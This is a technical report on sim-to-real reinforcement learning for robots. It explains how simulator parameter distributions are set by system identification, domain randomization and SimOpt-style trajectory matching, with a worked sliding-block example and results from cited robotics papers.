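# Learning simulator parameter distributions from real rollouts for robust reinforcement learning

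## What it means to learn a simulator's parameter distribution

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the numerical reward it receives for the results of its actions. Trials on a real robot are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers usually train the program in a simulator, which computes how a physical system would move. Every simulator has adjustable physical parameters, such as friction, mass, damping and delay, whose values someone has to choose. If the values are wrong, a policy that works in simulation can fail on the real robot. One family of methods addresses this by keeping a probability distribution over the values, training the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution, and correcting the distribution with recordings from the real system.

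### Policies, rollouts and the sim-to-real gap

The policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does, and it is usually a neural network. A rollout, also called a trajectory, is one recorded run of a policy, in simulation or on hardware. Its return is the total reward in that run, though many authors count later rewards slightly less by applying a discount factor just below one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over starting positions, sensor noise and whatever else changes from run to run.

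The simulator parameters, written ξ, are the simulator's adjustable quantities. A policy can be surprisingly sensitive to them. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopper at a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, then tested each policy at other masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall over when it tried to move forward. This was a sim-to-sim test, in which a second simulator, with parameters hidden from the learner, stood in for the real system.

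*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's returns in simulation and in reality. In this report, "sim-to-real gap" means the return lost on the real system by using the simulation-trained policy instead of the best possible policy. This quantity is more useful than the other two for judging a training method.

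Wrong parameter values are only one cause of the mismatch between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues also list links that are rigid in simulation but bend in reality, simplified contact, motors that respond instantly in simulation, and batteries whose voltage sags under load. A simulator that leaves out such effects may be unable to reproduce the real system at any setting of ξ. It is then misspecified, and better parameter values can only partly correct it.

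### A block on a floor

A block pushed across a floor is simple enough to work out by hand. The block has mass m and receives a push of known impulse J, which sets it moving at speed J/m. Friction μ slows it at the rate μg, with g = 9.8 m/s², so before it stops it slides a distance

d = J² / (2m²μg).

With m = 1 kg and J = 2 N·s, the results are these:

| Friction μ | Distance d |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 m |
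| 0.4 | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 | 0.41 m |
| 0.6 | 0.34 m |

Mass and friction enter the formula only as the product m²μ, so a 1 kg block with friction 0.4 and a 0.8 kg block with friction 0.625 slide equally far under every push. Parameters are identifiable when the available data distinguish their values from all others. Sliding distances alone cannot identify both m and μ, but they can identify μ once the block has been weighed.

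Suppose the block's task is to stop at 0.50 m after a single push, and the reward is −(d − 0.5)², with d in metres. The policy is one number, the impulse. An engineer who believes that μ = 0.3 will train a policy that pushes with 1.71 N·s, which is optimal in that simulator. If the real floor has μ = 0.5, the block stops at 0.30 m and the return is −0.04. The best possible push, 2.21 N·s, would have scored 0, so the sim-to-real gap is 0.04.

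### Three ways to set the parameters

Let p_φ(ξ) be the parameter distribution, the one from which training draws its simulators. The symbol φ stands for the distribution's own settings, for example a mean and a covariance. The training objective is

max over π of E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(ξ)} [ E_{τ ∼ p(τ | π, ξ)} [ R(τ) ] ],

where τ is a rollout and R(τ) its return. The inner average is the policy's expected return in one simulator, and the outer average runs over simulators. In practice the training program draws a new ξ at the start of each simulated rollout and holds it until the end. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, call this the most common approach, though one without a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every step would add a great deal of variance and can wreck the scene: if the cubes in a stack change size while their positions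 stay put, they lose contact or overlap. In the basic version the policy does not receive ξ as an input, so one policy has to cope with every simulator it might meet.

The oldest way to choose p_φ is to put all its probability on a single best value, which system identification classically estimates from the system's measured behaviour. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot hands, describes a typical procedure, which drives each joint with sinusoidal position commands, records the motion, replays the same commands in simulation, and picks the stiffness and damping that bring the simulated motion closest to the recorded one.

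Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. In its basic form, an engineer sets the distribution by hand and keeps it fixed. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) does this for a pole on a cart, drawing each parameter uniformly from an interval near its nominal value. *GzDRL* (2026) measures the effect of randomization on a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum. Policies trained with masses, inertias and motor time constants scaled by up to 10% in either direction averaged a reward of 643 over 1,000 randomized test episodes, against 440 for policies trained at fixed values. However, the test episodes also had randomized dynamics, which favours the policies trained with randomization, and rewards varied widely in both groups (standard deviations of 232 and 176).

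The remaining option is to start from a distribution and update it with real data, which Muratore and colleagues call adaptive domain randomization. It costs time on the real system, which hand-set randomization avoids. The block shows what the data can buy. Suppose again that the real friction is 0.5:

| Training distribution for μ | Best push | Real stopping point | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
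| All on 0.3 (wrong estimate) | 1.71 N·s | 0.30 m | −0.0400 |
| All on 0.5 (right estimate) | 2.21 N·s | 0.50 m | 0 |
| Equal weight on 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.96 N·s | 0.39 m | −0.0113 |
| Half on 0.5, a quarter each on 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.17 N·s | 0.48 m | −0.0004 |

The equal-weight policy is a compromise that isn't exactly right for any of the four floors. *Phys2Real* (2025) reports that randomized policies in robots also often fall back on averaged behaviour, which gives up performance for robustness. This row also shows why the performance gap can mislead. The policy's average return is −0.0163 in its training simulators and −0.0113 in reality, a difference of only 0.005, but its real return is 0.0113 lower than that of the best push.

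The compromise hurts performance more when the policy cannot correct itself during a run. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) compared two simulated tasks with uncertain friction. In one, a robot arm could keep pushing an object until it reached the target, and training over a wide uniform range of friction values worked remarkably well. In the other, the arm had only one attempt to slide a puck to its target, much like the block, and training over the same range gave very poor results.

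*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) provides more direct evidence for measurement. In its experiment, the learner did not know the mass and length of a simulated pendulum. The experiment varied the number of rollouts used for identification and the width of the training band around the resulting estimate. Returns were negative, with values nearer zero better. With no data and no randomization, the policy scored −771 on the hidden pendulum. Ten identification rollouts raised this to −344, and fifty to −337. Randomizing over the full plausible range without any data gave only −749, even though that range contained the true pendulum. Once any data were available, a band of ±50% around the estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198.

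This is good evidence for measuring first, but the setting favours measurement. Rizvi and Tomar stress that the simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly and that only two parameters were unknown, and they expect breadth to matter more when the simulator is misspecified. Even in this experiment, a wider band helped when the starting guess was much further from the truth and no data were available. They also set the widths by hand at every data budget, so the study compares a point estimate with fixed bands around it and does not test a distribution that narrows as data come in. There is also a parallel with the block's m²μ, since most of the improvement came without accurate values for the individual parameters. After fifty rollouts, the estimate was still 0.64 from the true values, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

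### The loop and its three possible targets

Methods that learn the distribution mostly share one loop:

1. Start with a distribution p_φ(ξ), based on data sheets, earlier measurements or judgement.
2. Train a policy on simulators drawn from it.
3. Run the policy on the real system and record some rollouts.
4. Update φ with those rollouts.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new distribution, or stop when the real performance is good enough or the budget for real runs is gone.

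Some methods shorten the process by going through the loop once, using rollouts logged in advance. Others shorten it by collecting data with a special policy that perturbs the system, as Rizvi and Tomar did with random torques. But methods differ mainly in the goal of step 4.

One way to update p_φ is to shift it toward parameters that make simulated rollouts behave like real ones. This requires a discrepancy, a number that measures how far a simulated rollout is from a real one. For the block, the obvious choice is the difference between the simulated and real stopping points. For a robot arm, someone has to decide how to weight errors in joint angles against errors in object position, and that decision affects the learned distribution.

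An update can instead try to infer which values of the parameters ξ are probable given the recorded rollouts. The result is a posterior, the distribution over ξ obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the data. Computing it requires a model of how likely each observation is at each ξ, or a way to approximate that model by running the simulator many times. The width of the posterior shows how much uncertainty about ξ remains after accounting for the data.

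The last option is to maximize real return directly. Muratore and colleagues describe this as a two-level problem. The lower level trains a policy for a given distribution, and the upper level searches for the distribution whose policy gets the highest return on the real system. The distribution doesn't have to be accurate. In the block task, all distributions for which the best push is 2.21 N·s are equally good. However, each candidate distribution needs its own trained policy and its own real runs, with a reward that is measurable outside the simulator. Using simulated return instead would be a mistake, because the update could then increase it by making the simulated task easier.

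If the simulator can reproduce the real system and the data are plentiful and informative, the three targets lead to much the same policy, because the right parameters give the right behaviour and training on them gives a high real return. With a misspecified simulator, the targets can lead to different policies, since the parameter setting that best matches a recorded motion may not be the one that trains the best policy.

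The loop combines older techniques. Muratore and colleagues trace system identification in robotics to linear regression on rigid-body dynamics in 1986. They credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer of a controller from a noisy simulation to a robot, in 1995. Domain randomization became popular with work by Tobin and colleagues on camera images (2017) and by Peng and colleagues on dynamics (2018). By then, EPOpt had already combined randomized training with a Bayesian update, but only in simulation. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) presented SimOpt, which ran the loop on two real robots with behaviour matching as its target. BayesSim followed in 2019 with a posterior that could have several peaks. The idea has since become ordinary advice, and the six-step recipe for sim-to-real transfer from Aljalbout and colleagues ends with adjusting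 the simulation parameters based on real performance and retraining.

### Uncertainty about one value, or variation between runs

A distribution over friction can describe either uncertainty or variation. It describes uncertainty if the floor has one fixed friction that nobody knows, and variation if the friction differs from run to run because the block lands on different patches of floor. The training objective looks the same in both cases, but the update should differ. If the friction is fixed, the distribution should narrow toward a single value as data accumulate. If it varies, more data should improve the estimate of the spread without eliminating the spread itself.

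Mistaking real variation for uncertainty about a fixed value can lead to training the policy on the wrong friction. Suppose that half of all runs have μ = 0.4 and half have μ = 0.5, so that the standard push of 2 N·s sends the block 0.51 m or 0.41 m. A method that assumes one fixed friction and attributes the scatter to measurement error will settle near the average distance of 0.46 m, which corresponds to μ = 0.44. If it assumes an error of 2 cm per measurement, its posterior after 100 pushes has a standard deviation of only about 0.002. The posterior is then concentrated around a friction that the floor never has, and the policy trains on neither of the real ones. The opposite mistake, treating uncertainty as permanent variation, is milder. It keeps the distribution wide for longer than necessary, so the policy continues to sacrifice some performance to handle a range of frictions.

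Papers do not always make clear whether the distribution describes variation in the parameters or uncertainty about fixed values. Muratore and colleagues define the parameters as random variables with an unknown distribution, which suggests variation, but elsewhere in the same review they interpret the distribution as representing uncertainty. Rajeswaran and colleagues say explicitly that theirs represents a subjective belief about the target system. Their update assumes one value of ξ throughout a rollout, although they also mention wear and tear, which would change the true value over months. BayesSim also infers a fixed setting. Real machines usually involve both uncertainty and variation. The mass of a robot's arm is constant but may be wrong in the simulator, while surface friction, temperature and battery charge change.

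Current practice sometimes separates the two kinds of spread implicitly. *AdaDexTrack* identifies single values for the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints, which stay the same across tasks, and uses a larger randomization range for the mass and friction of the objects the hand picks up. A fuller statistical model can represent both kinds, with one distribution for how friction varies across the floor and another for the remaining uncertainty about that variation. Fitting it takes repeated runs under comparable conditions, because a single slide of the block cannot show whether the next one will go as far.

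## Choosing the parameters, the starting range and the real experiments

Before the first iteration, an engineer has to decide which parameters to include in ξ, how wide their initial distribution should be, and what the real system should do while its sensors record. These decisions limit what later updates can learn, because an update cannot correct a parameter left out of ξ or separate two parameters whose effects look the same in the recordings.

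### Which parameters to include

A parameter belongs in ξ if its value is uncertain and a plausible error in it would change the policy's performance. For the block, this excludes gravity, because its value is known, and colour, because it doesn't affect performance. The second condition is easy to check in a simulator by changing one parameter slightly, rerunning the same commands and measuring how far the motion shifts. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) scales each change to the parameter's plausible range. In its example, a step of 0.001 changes a friction coefficient by roughly 0.2% but a motor gain by only 0.001%, so using equal steps makes friction look more influential than it is.

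The formula that uses a parameter also matters, because an extra parameter in the wrong formula can give larger errors than leaving it out. Real motors deliver less torque than the controller requests when the request is large, and many simulators don't model this. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, tried several corrections on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and compared the errors in two jumps with the errors under no correction. Multiplying every torque by one fitted constant made the errors 30% and 54% larger. A curve that flattens at high torque, with separate settings for the hip, thigh and calf motors, made them 45% and 24% smaller. With one setting shared by all the motors, the same curve reduced the error in the forward jump but increased it in the turning jump.

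Randomly drawn values for a body's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia can describe an object that could not exist. Sobanbabu and colleagues avoid this by searching over the ten entries of a triangular matrix, from which they compute inertial values that are always physically valid. Engineers can also reduce the number of parameters by making some of them share a value. On a Booster K1 humanoid, Shin and colleagues grouped the joints by motor type and limb segment, with left and right sharing values, so eight delay settings covered the whole robot.

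### How wide the first distribution should be

Chebotar and colleagues tested how the width of the parameter distribution affects training, using a simulated cabinet and randomizing only its sideways position. With a standard deviation of about 2 cm (the variance they list corresponds to 2.6 cm), the policy learned to open the drawer. As they widened the distribution to 10 cm, policies still reached the handle but failed to open the drawer. When they randomized the position along all three axes, training again worked only at 2 cm, and the other policies did not learn to reach the handle.

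The policy's inputs included the handle's position, so it had the information it needed to adjust. It seems to have failed because a small network could learn only so much in 200 training iterations. With a larger network or longer training, the policy might have coped with a wider range, but Chebotar and colleagues do not report trying either.

In their other task, a robot swings a peg on a rope into a hole. A wide distribution over the sizes of the peg and its box and the properties of the rope produced many instances with no solution, because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope too short. More training would not solve this problem, since training on these instances uses up computing time and teaches the policy nothing useful.

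A narrow starting distribution can still reach true parameter values far from it if the update can move the distribution. In further simulated tests, Chebotar and colleagues placed the target cabinet 15 cm or 22 cm away from the position used in training. Starting from a conservative distribution, their method needed three rounds of training and updating for the smaller offset and five for the larger. A Gaussian distribution can move like this because it gives every value some probability. A uniform starting range is riskier in a Bayesian update, because values outside the range start with zero probability and stay there whatever the data.

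Hardware tests also favour a moderate range, though not on every task. Sobanbabu and colleagues trained Go2 policies over a nominal range, with body mass between 80% and 120% of its default, and over a heavy range nearly twice as wide. On the real robot, which carried a 4.7 kg payload, training over the heavy range raised the error by 75% on a forward jump, 40% on a turning jump and 6% on velocity tracking, but lowered it by 15% on tracking commanded body tilt.

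An engineer with no real data can at least remove simulators in which the task is impossible. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that starts from a deliberately too wide range and shifts probability toward simulators where the current policy earns high returns. A penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, keeps the learned distribution from narrowing to a few easy cases. For the torso size of a simulated hopper, the method narrowed an initial range of −0.1 to 0.2 to about 0.00 to 0.09, and seven runs gave closely matching results.

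However, a simulator can be solvable without being realistic. In the same experiments, the learned range for the hopper's friction still ran from −3 to 3, although negative friction does not exist. The method also measures solvability by the current policy's return, so it may discard settings that are solvable but difficult, and the real system could have such settings. The method is a reasonable way to narrow a range, but engineers still have to impose physical limits themselves.

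### A bound on the gap under uniform randomization

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses mathematically how much performance is lost by training on a broad range of simulators. It assumes N candidate simulators, one of which matches the real system exactly. Training finds the policy with the best average return when all N are equally likely. The policy has memory, so it can use earlier steps in a rollout to work out which system it faces. A rollout lasts H steps, and the largest possible sim-to-real gap is of order H.

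The first result requires the simulators to be δ-separated. This means that for every pair of simulators there is at least one state and action for which their probability distributions over the next state differ by at least δ, when the absolute differences are summed over all next states. The gap is then at most of order

D N³ log(NH) log²(SNH/δ) / δ⁴,

where S is the number of states and D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithms, doubling the number of candidates multiplies the bound by eight, and halving δ multiplies it by sixteen. Rollout length enters only through logarithms, because a policy that has identified its simulator can act optimally for the rest of the run.

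Without separation, two candidates may be so alike that the policy never finds out which one it is in. The bound becomes

D √(N³ H log(NH)),

which grows more slowly with N but faster with H. The average loss per step still shrinks as rollouts get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order √(DNH) in the worst case. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites the growth with the number of simulators as N³ log N, which is close to the separated case, and attributes it partly to the fact that uniform randomization ignores any data already available from the target system.

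One factor of N comes from optimizing the average return over N simulators. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The policy with the best average return then has an average loss of at most C, so its losses across the N simulators add up to at most NC. In the worst case, the entire sum falls on the one simulator that matches reality. Averaging over many irrelevant simulators can be harmful for the same reason, because training may accept a large loss in one simulator for small gains in the others.

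For continuous parameters, Chen and colleagues replace N with the probability that a random draw lands close to the real system. The main term of the bound is divided by this probability. The bound also assumes that the policy's return changes smoothly near the true parameters. Doubling the ranges of three independent parameters, when those ranges already include the true values, cuts the probability to an eighth and makes the main term at least eight times larger if nothing else in it shrinks. If the range misses the true values by too much, the probability is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

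These are worst-case guarantees, and Chen and colleagues say that the dependence on N and δ in the separated case may not be tight, so the formulas cannot predict the loss of a particular robot. The assumptions are also demanding, since a robot that falls and cannot get up violates the condition on D. Without that condition, the gap can be of order H. Memory also doesn't help when the robot pushes the block only once, because the policy sees the result only after that push.

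### When realism makes learning harder

The position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the constraints engineers add to improve transfer, such as accurate parameter values, can impede learning. Its main example is the size of humanoid robots. Early in training, the policy explores by sending random target angles to the joints, and a controller multiplies the difference between target and actual angle by a gain to set the torque. If a robot grows by a factor c in every dimension, the gain it needs grows as c⁴, while the maximum torque of its motors grows only as c³. A robot twice as large therefore needs sixteen times the gain but has only eight times the torque. The same random targets push its motors to their limits sooner, which makes exploration less productive. Lower gains would make learning easier, but the policy would transfer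 poorly.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose training in two simulators. The first is idealized, with low gains and no joint friction, delay or torque limits. While the policy learns there, a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture. A new policy then trains in a realistic simulator, with a reward for following those predictions. They used this procedure for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, where three of the four authors work. They report no comparison with training directly in the realistic simulator, so their result shows that the procedure can work, but not that it works better. If they are right, p_φ can be simpler while the policy learns how to move, but needs to be realistic in the final stage of training.

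### Which parameters the data can separate

Pushes reveal only the product m²μ, so even a thousand of them cannot distinguish the 1 kg block with friction 0.4 from the 0.8 kg block with friction 0.625. A steady pull can. While a force F drags the block, its acceleration is

a = F/m − μg.

At 20 N, the first block accelerates at 16.1 m/s² and the second at 18.9 m/s². For the first block, the only other combination that fits both the pushes and the pull is a mass of 0.24 kg with a friction of 6.7. Any sensible starting range excludes a friction that high.

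The Fisher information matrix, written I here, puts this idea into numbers. Suppose that each measurement has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let s be the list of derivatives of the predicted measurement with respect to each parameter. Then

I = (1/σ²) Σ s sᵀ,

where the sum runs over measurements. Each diagonal entry gives the information about one parameter if all the others are known, and the off-diagonal entries show how much the parameters' effects overlap. By a result known as the Cramér–Rao bound, the covariance of any unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of I. With pushes alone, the two derivatives of the sliding distance always have the same ratio, so I has no inverse and no amount of data gives a finite bound for m or μ separately.

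Now suppose that an engineer makes two pulls on the 1 kg block and measures the acceleration each time with a noise of 1 m/s². The information about mass is as follows:

| Two pulls | If friction is known | If friction is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 N and 20 N | 800 | 0 |
| 10 N and 20 N | 500 | 50 |
| 5 N and 20 N | 425 | 112.5 |
| 5 N and 10 N | 125 | 12.5 |

Two hard pulls look best for estimating a block's mass if friction is known, but otherwise they can't separate mass from friction, because a heavier block with less friction could accelerate at the same rate. A hard pull and a gentle one give less information in total but separate the two parameters much better.

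Robots show the same kind of overlap. In the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues found that the joints' compliance and damping were correlated, because more damping can compensate for too much compliance. When Sobanbabu and colleagues estimated the mass and inertia of the Go2's body with its 4.7 kg payload, the estimated mass rose by only 2.44 kg, while two of the rotational inertias rose far more than the payload's shape could explain. The fitted simulator still predicted the robot's motion better than the original one and produced better policies.

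Whether such compensating errors matter depends on the task. A policy that only pushes the block performs equally well with either pair of values, but a policy that drags it needs the right pair. Good predictions on the recorded motions therefore don't show that the parameters are right, and proofs that an estimate converges to the true values have to assume identifiability. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting a model of a simulated mass and damper to two data sets. The effects of the two parameters overlapped strongly in only one of them. Each fit matched its data to within the noise, but the fit to the overlapping data had large parameter errors and predicted a new trajectory much less accurately than the other fit.

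### Where the real data come from

Rollouts of the task policy are the most convenient source of real data, since the loop runs that policy anyway. They cover the motions that matter for the task, and a few can be enough. Chebotar and colleagues collected three per round. But these rollouts often repeat similar motions, so they may never distinguish parameters that would matter to a slightly different policy. Later policies can also move the system into conditions the earlier rollouts didn't cover.

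A person can collect demonstrations by guiding or remotely controlling the machine before any policy works. A skilled demonstrator can keep the machine away from danger, but may also avoid the slips and collisions that would provide information about friction. Sobanbabu and colleagues used their 60 seconds of remote-controlled walking only to check the fitted simulator's predictions, and fitted the parameters to other recordings.

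Using logged data from earlier operation requires no new time on the robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* studies this case, in which an engineer fits the distribution to a fixed dataset before training. However, the engineer cannot add motions that the log lacks. If the log contains only pushes of the block, the engineer cannot estimate m and μ separately, however long the log is.

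The remaining option is to design a trajectory specifically to reveal the parameters. This takes planning and time on the real system, and the recorded motion may have little to do with the task.

### Designing informative trajectories

In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) observe that an exploratory motion usually needs a less accurate simulator than the task does. A robot must know a ball's mass to hit it to a particular spot, but almost any contact with the ball helps reveal its mass. Their method trains an exploration policy in simulation to minimize the trace of I⁻¹, which is a lower bound on the total squared error of the estimates. Because the true parameters are not yet known, the method averages this objective over a starting distribution. The robot then runs the exploration policy once, an optimizer fits the parameters to the recording, and a task policy trains in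 the corrected simulator.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to balance a rod with an unknown mass distribution. Estimates from random exploration led to average tilts between 4.2 and 15.3, depending on where the mass lay, while targeted exploration reduced the tilt to 0.72 or less. In a ball-striking task, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 28%, which is still low.

On a real arm, the method balanced the rod in 6 of 9 attempts and slid a puck into its target zone in 7 of 10. Policies trained with domain randomization alone succeeded in 0 of 9 and 3 of 10. Those policies used no real data, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of taking real measurements from the benefit of choosing them well. The arm did worst when the rod's centre of mass was near the middle, succeeding in 1 of 3 attempts, because the recorded motion left the rod's mass distribution ambiguous.

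Sobanbabu and colleagues come closer to isolating the benefit of design. The first stage of their method fits parameters to motions from hand-designed routines and existing walking policies. The second stage, which gives the method its name of SPI-Active, searches for commands that minimize the trace of I⁻¹, runs them on the robot and fits again. The chosen commands led to faster movement and more high-torque gaits. The table gives the error on the real Go2 as a fraction of the error without any parameter fitting:

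| Task | First stage only | With designed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Velocity tracking | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt tracking | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first-stage data hardly helped with tilt, probably because the robot had not rolled and pitched enough, but the designed commands helped considerably. The paper's main reported improvement, 42 to 63%, applies to the other three tasks. To check whether part of the gain came simply from collecting more data, Sobanbabu and colleagues also collected a second round with random commands for the forward jump. The designed commands still gave the smallest distance error, 3.6 cm.

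Shin and colleagues argue that the trace is not a good enough target. It does take overlap between parameters into account, but a robot can also improve it by moving more violently while some parameters remain hard to separate. Their method, Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design (IDTD), starts from the information about parameter i that remains when all the others are unknown:

R_i = I_ii − I_i,rest (I_rest,rest)⁻¹ I_rest,i.

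This quantity is a Schur complement and appears in the last column of the table of pulls. The method divides it by I_ii^α, with α between 0.7 and 1, to get a score. At α = 1, the score is the fraction of the information that remains, which is 0 for the two 20 N pulls and 26% for pulls of 5 N and 20 N.

The method then divides a ten-second trajectory into five segments and gives each parameter its best score from any segment. It searches for commands that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these scores. The logarithm penalizes commands that leave any parameter with a low score in every segment. Scoring the segments separately allows one part of the motion to reveal friction and another to reveal inertia.

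In simulation, where the true values were available, the average parameter errors as percentages of the search range were:

| Robot and number of parameters | Ordinary commands | SPI-Active | Smallest-eigenvalue design | IDTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped, 50 | 11.20 | 10.28 | 13.54 | 7.31 |
| G1 humanoid, 68 | 10.50 | 3.72 | 5.15 | 1.28 |
| Crazyflie quadrotor, 17 | 2.66 | 2.79 | 1.59 | 2.11 |

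The smallest-eigenvalue design maximizes information in the direction where the data are least informative, and it did best on the quadrotor. IDTD's error was 39.6% lower than SPI-Active's, averaged over the three robots. Without the division by I_ii, the error on the Go2 rose from 7.31% to 22.68%. However, Shin and colleagues set α separately for each group of parameters, so α may need tuning for a new robot.

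The column for ordinary commands is the closest available comparison with task rollouts, because there the robot follows its usual commands. Shin and colleagues also retrained walking policies for the Go2 with each set of estimates and tested the policies in the simulator with the true values. With the original parameters, the policy fell in 22.35% of runs. Data from ordinary commands reduced this to 2.59%, SPI-Active to 1.81% and IDTD to 0.71%. Most of the improvement came from using real data, and designing the trajectory added a smaller gain.

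The advantage was smaller still on the real K1 humanoid. IDTD reduced the prediction error on new trajectories by 14.4% relative to the original simulator, compared with 11.9% for ordinary commands and 10.0% for SPI-Active. Shin and colleagues describe the improvement in control as limited. Designed trajectories therefore look most useful when a simulator has many parameters with overlapping effects and ordinary motion doesn't excite all of them. They may not be worth the extra work for a simple task with informative rollouts.

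### Keeping the robot safe and working with partial observations

Informative motions are often risky. A 20 N pull over half a metre brings the 1 kg block to 4 m/s, and it slides another 2 m after release. Limiting the pulls to 5 N and 10 N shortens the slide to less than 0.8 m, but the information about mass falls from 112.5 to 12.5.

On a legged robot, a policy trained from scratch to maximize information can behave erratically. Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore kept an existing walking policy fixed and searched only over its commands, such as speed, gait and body tilt, with a penalty for simulated falls. Shin and colleagues also kept the policy fixed. This precaution is sensible, but the simulator used to predict falls still has uncertain parameters, so the first real runs need conservative limits. The approach also requires a policy that can already walk in several ways, which a new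 kind of robot may not have. Sobanbabu and colleagues did not try commands chosen this way on their humanoid, partly because of the safety risk.

Sensors also limit what an engineer can estimate. Sobanbabu and colleagues used motion capture to track the Go2's body. The K1 had only joint encoders and an inertial sensor, so Shin and colleagues left the body's mass and inertia out of ξ and concentrated on the motors and joints. In the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues could track the peg with a depth camera, but not the rope's changing bend.

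Missing observations affect how a simulated rollout can be compared with a real one. If the sensors record the full state, the simulator can start from a recorded state, replay the recorded actions and compare the results. Sobanbabu and colleagues did this in short clips, because replayed actions don't respond to the simulated motion and small errors accumulate. In their tests, very short clips missed slow effects and long ones became unstable, so they drew clip lengths at random between 0.05 and 2 seconds.

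The state of a bending rope partway through a real run is unknown, so the simulator cannot start from it. Chebotar and colleagues instead ran the policy in simulation, where it reacted to the simulated motion. They compared this closed-loop method with replaying the recorded actions open-loop in the simulated drawer task, after removing the cabinet's sideways position from the discrepancy. Only the closed-loop rollouts still led to meaningful updates. The researchers' explanation is that the policy moves the arm differently when the cabinet is in a different place, so the joint angles carry information about the cabinet's position. They give no figures for the comparison, which covers one kind of task.

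Feedback can also hide a wrong parameter. Suppose a controller adjusts its pull on the block until the block rests at exactly 0.50 m. The final position will be the same whatever the friction, so a discrepancy based on that position alone will be the same for a good simulator and a bad one. The discrepancy should also include the forces the controller applied along the way, because those would still differ.

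## Updating the distribution by matching simulated to real trajectories

The most direct way to use recorded rollouts is to search for simulator parameters that reproduce them. The search needs a discrepancy measure that compares each simulated rollout with the real one, and a procedure that shifts the parameter distribution toward values with low discrepancy. SimOpt, from Chebotar and colleagues, does this while keeping a full distribution. Many engineers now run a similar search but keep only the single best value.

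### One round of SimOpt

SimOpt represents p_φ(ξ) as a Gaussian with a mean and a full covariance matrix, so φ can include correlations between parameters. Round i has six steps:

1. Train a policy π_i on simulators drawn from the current distribution p_φi.
2. Run π_i on the real system and record the observations, τ_real.
3. Draw many parameter settings ξ from p_φi.
4. Run the same policy in the simulator at each setting to get a simulated rollout τ_ξ.
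5. Give each setting the score c(ξ) = D(τ_ξ, τ_real), where D is the discrepancy.
6. Shift the Gaussian toward settings with low scores, but by no more than a fixed KL divergence ε.

Only step 1 uses the reward, so it doesn't have to be measured on the real system. D compares only the quantities that the real system's sensors record, so they don't have to record everything the simulator computes.

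Ideally, the method would solve

min over φ of E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(ξ)} [ E_{τ_ξ ∼ p(τ | π_φ, ξ)} [ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ] ],

where π_φ is the policy trained on p_φ. But π_φ changes with φ, so testing a single candidate would require training a new policy and running it on the robot. SimOpt avoids this by keeping the policy from the current round fixed during the update:

min over φ_{i+1} of E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(i+1)} [ E_{τ_ξ ∼ p(τ | π_i, ξ)} [ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ] ], subject to KL(p_φ(i+1) ‖ p_φi) ≤ ε.

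The discrepancy adds up the differences between simulated and real observations o_t over the rollout:

D = w₁ Σ_t |W(o_t,sim − o_t,real)| + w₂ Σ_t ‖W(o_t,sim − o_t,real)‖².

The first sum (L1) grows in proportion to the errors, while the second (L2) grows with their squares, so a few large errors can dominate it. W holds a weight for each type of observation. Chebotar and colleagues set w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to 1, and smoothed the differences over time so that a slight misalignment between two similar motions would not count as a large error.

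### How the scores move the Gaussian

The simulator does not provide derivatives of the score with respect to ξ, so SimOpt relies on samples alone. Its update is based on relative entropy policy search (REPS), which in its standard form gives sample k the weight

w_k ∝ exp(−c_k / η).

The temperature η controls how strongly the update favours low scores. At a high temperature all samples count almost equally and the distribution barely moves, while at a low one the best few samples receive nearly all the weight. REPS finds the temperature that matches the KL limit by minimizing

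g(η) = ηε + η log[ (1/K) Σ_k exp(−c_k / η) ],

where K is the number of samples. The weighted mean and covariance of the samples then define the new Gaussian.

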